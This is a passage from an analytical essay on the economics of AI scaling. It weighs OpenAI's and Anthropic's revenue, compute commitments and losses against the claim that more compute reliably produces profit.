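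DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, tested the second assumption before the deal closed. It released R1, a capable reasoning model priced at about a fortieth of its rivals' prices. In response, Amodei persuaded Lightspeed that more scale could improve on some of DeepSeek's innovations, and argued that what mattered was whether a new model was better than Anthropic's. Lightspeed wired $1 billion on the day Nvidia's shares fell 17%.

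Ilya Sutskever, who now runs a company called SSI, told Patel in November 2025 that companies loved scaling because it offered "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". With research, a company pays people to look for something and may get nothing. This explains well why the curves appealed to managers with money to allocate. But he was talking about technical risk. A company that scales up pretraining can be sure of getting a better model, but not of selling it at a profit.

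Sutskever added that he no longer believed another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and that the field was returning to an age of research. He has an interest in saying so, because SSI competes with much larger companies by pursuing different ideas. SSI had raised $3 billion, and when Patel asked how it would make money, he said the answer would reveal itself. Its investors can't have relied on a revenue forecast, and probably didn't rely on a scaling curve either.

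### Revenue and spending so far

By 2026 OpenAI was showing outsiders a different kind of curve, which compared its annualised revenue with its computing capacity in gigawatts of electrical power (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). The table adds the ratio between the two, along with the figures Amodei gave Patel for Anthropic.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
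| OpenAI, annualised revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |
| OpenAI, compute | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | about 1.9 GW |
| OpenAI, revenue per gigawatt | $10 billion | $10 billion | about $10.5 billion |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue | $100 million | $1 billion | $9–10 billion |

Friar concludes that revenue directly tracks compute, and believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. Altman (2025) had already called increasing compute "the literal key to increasing revenue" on his blog. But three data points can't show whether compute raised revenue or revenue raised compute. A company with more customers needs more computers and has more money to buy them. The capacity in the table is also used to serve customers, not just to train models, so we can learn little from the table about the return on a larger training run.

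OpenAI's revenue grew in proportion to its compute. That is far better than the falling returns in the loss curves, but revenue didn't grow faster than compute, as one might expect if the value of compute were super-exponential. The revenue was also barely enough to pay for the computers. Amodei estimated that a gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year, and OpenAI was earning about $10 billion from each. If both figures stay the same, OpenAI won't make a profit even if it multiplies its compute and revenue by ten. To make a profit, it needs to earn more from each gigawatt or pay less for it.

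OpenAI's spending supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. Fortune (2025) put OpenAI's revenue at about $13 billion a year. This is lower than Friar's figure, partly because annualised revenue exceeds actual sales when a company is growing. SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a report that OpenAI's loss would more than double in 2026, to $17 billion.

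Fortune reported that OpenAI had made an even larger long-term commitment of about $1.4 trillion to build 30 gigawatts of capacity. If each gigawatt brought in $10 billion a year, the total would be $300 billion a year, around 15 times OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025.

Anthropic has grown faster from a smaller base. Amodei said that the company added another few billion dollars of annualised revenue in January 2026. It was still unprofitable in 2025, with an expected loss of about $3 billion, according to Big Technology. Patel said the company had told investors it planned to be profitable from 2028. Amodei said it could make a profit as early as 2026 if revenue grew fast enough, because in his view a laboratory makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it.

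Epoch AI put industry-wide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in May 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls investments on this scale a bet on uncertain returns, since many businesses are struggling to adopt AI successfully. It warns that companies may cut spending sharply if the revenue doesn't come, which would slow the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Too little revenue could therefore end this trend even if the loss curve stayed straight.

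Friar acknowledges that OpenAI has to plan infrastructure years before it needs it, and says it therefore commits money in stages as demand appears. In July 2026 she listed the evidence behind its investment decisions: growth in users and workloads, commitments from businesses, developers' use of its models, how fully its computers are used, revenue, and progress in capability and efficiency. A forecast of a model's loss could count only as evidence of progress in capability and efficiency.
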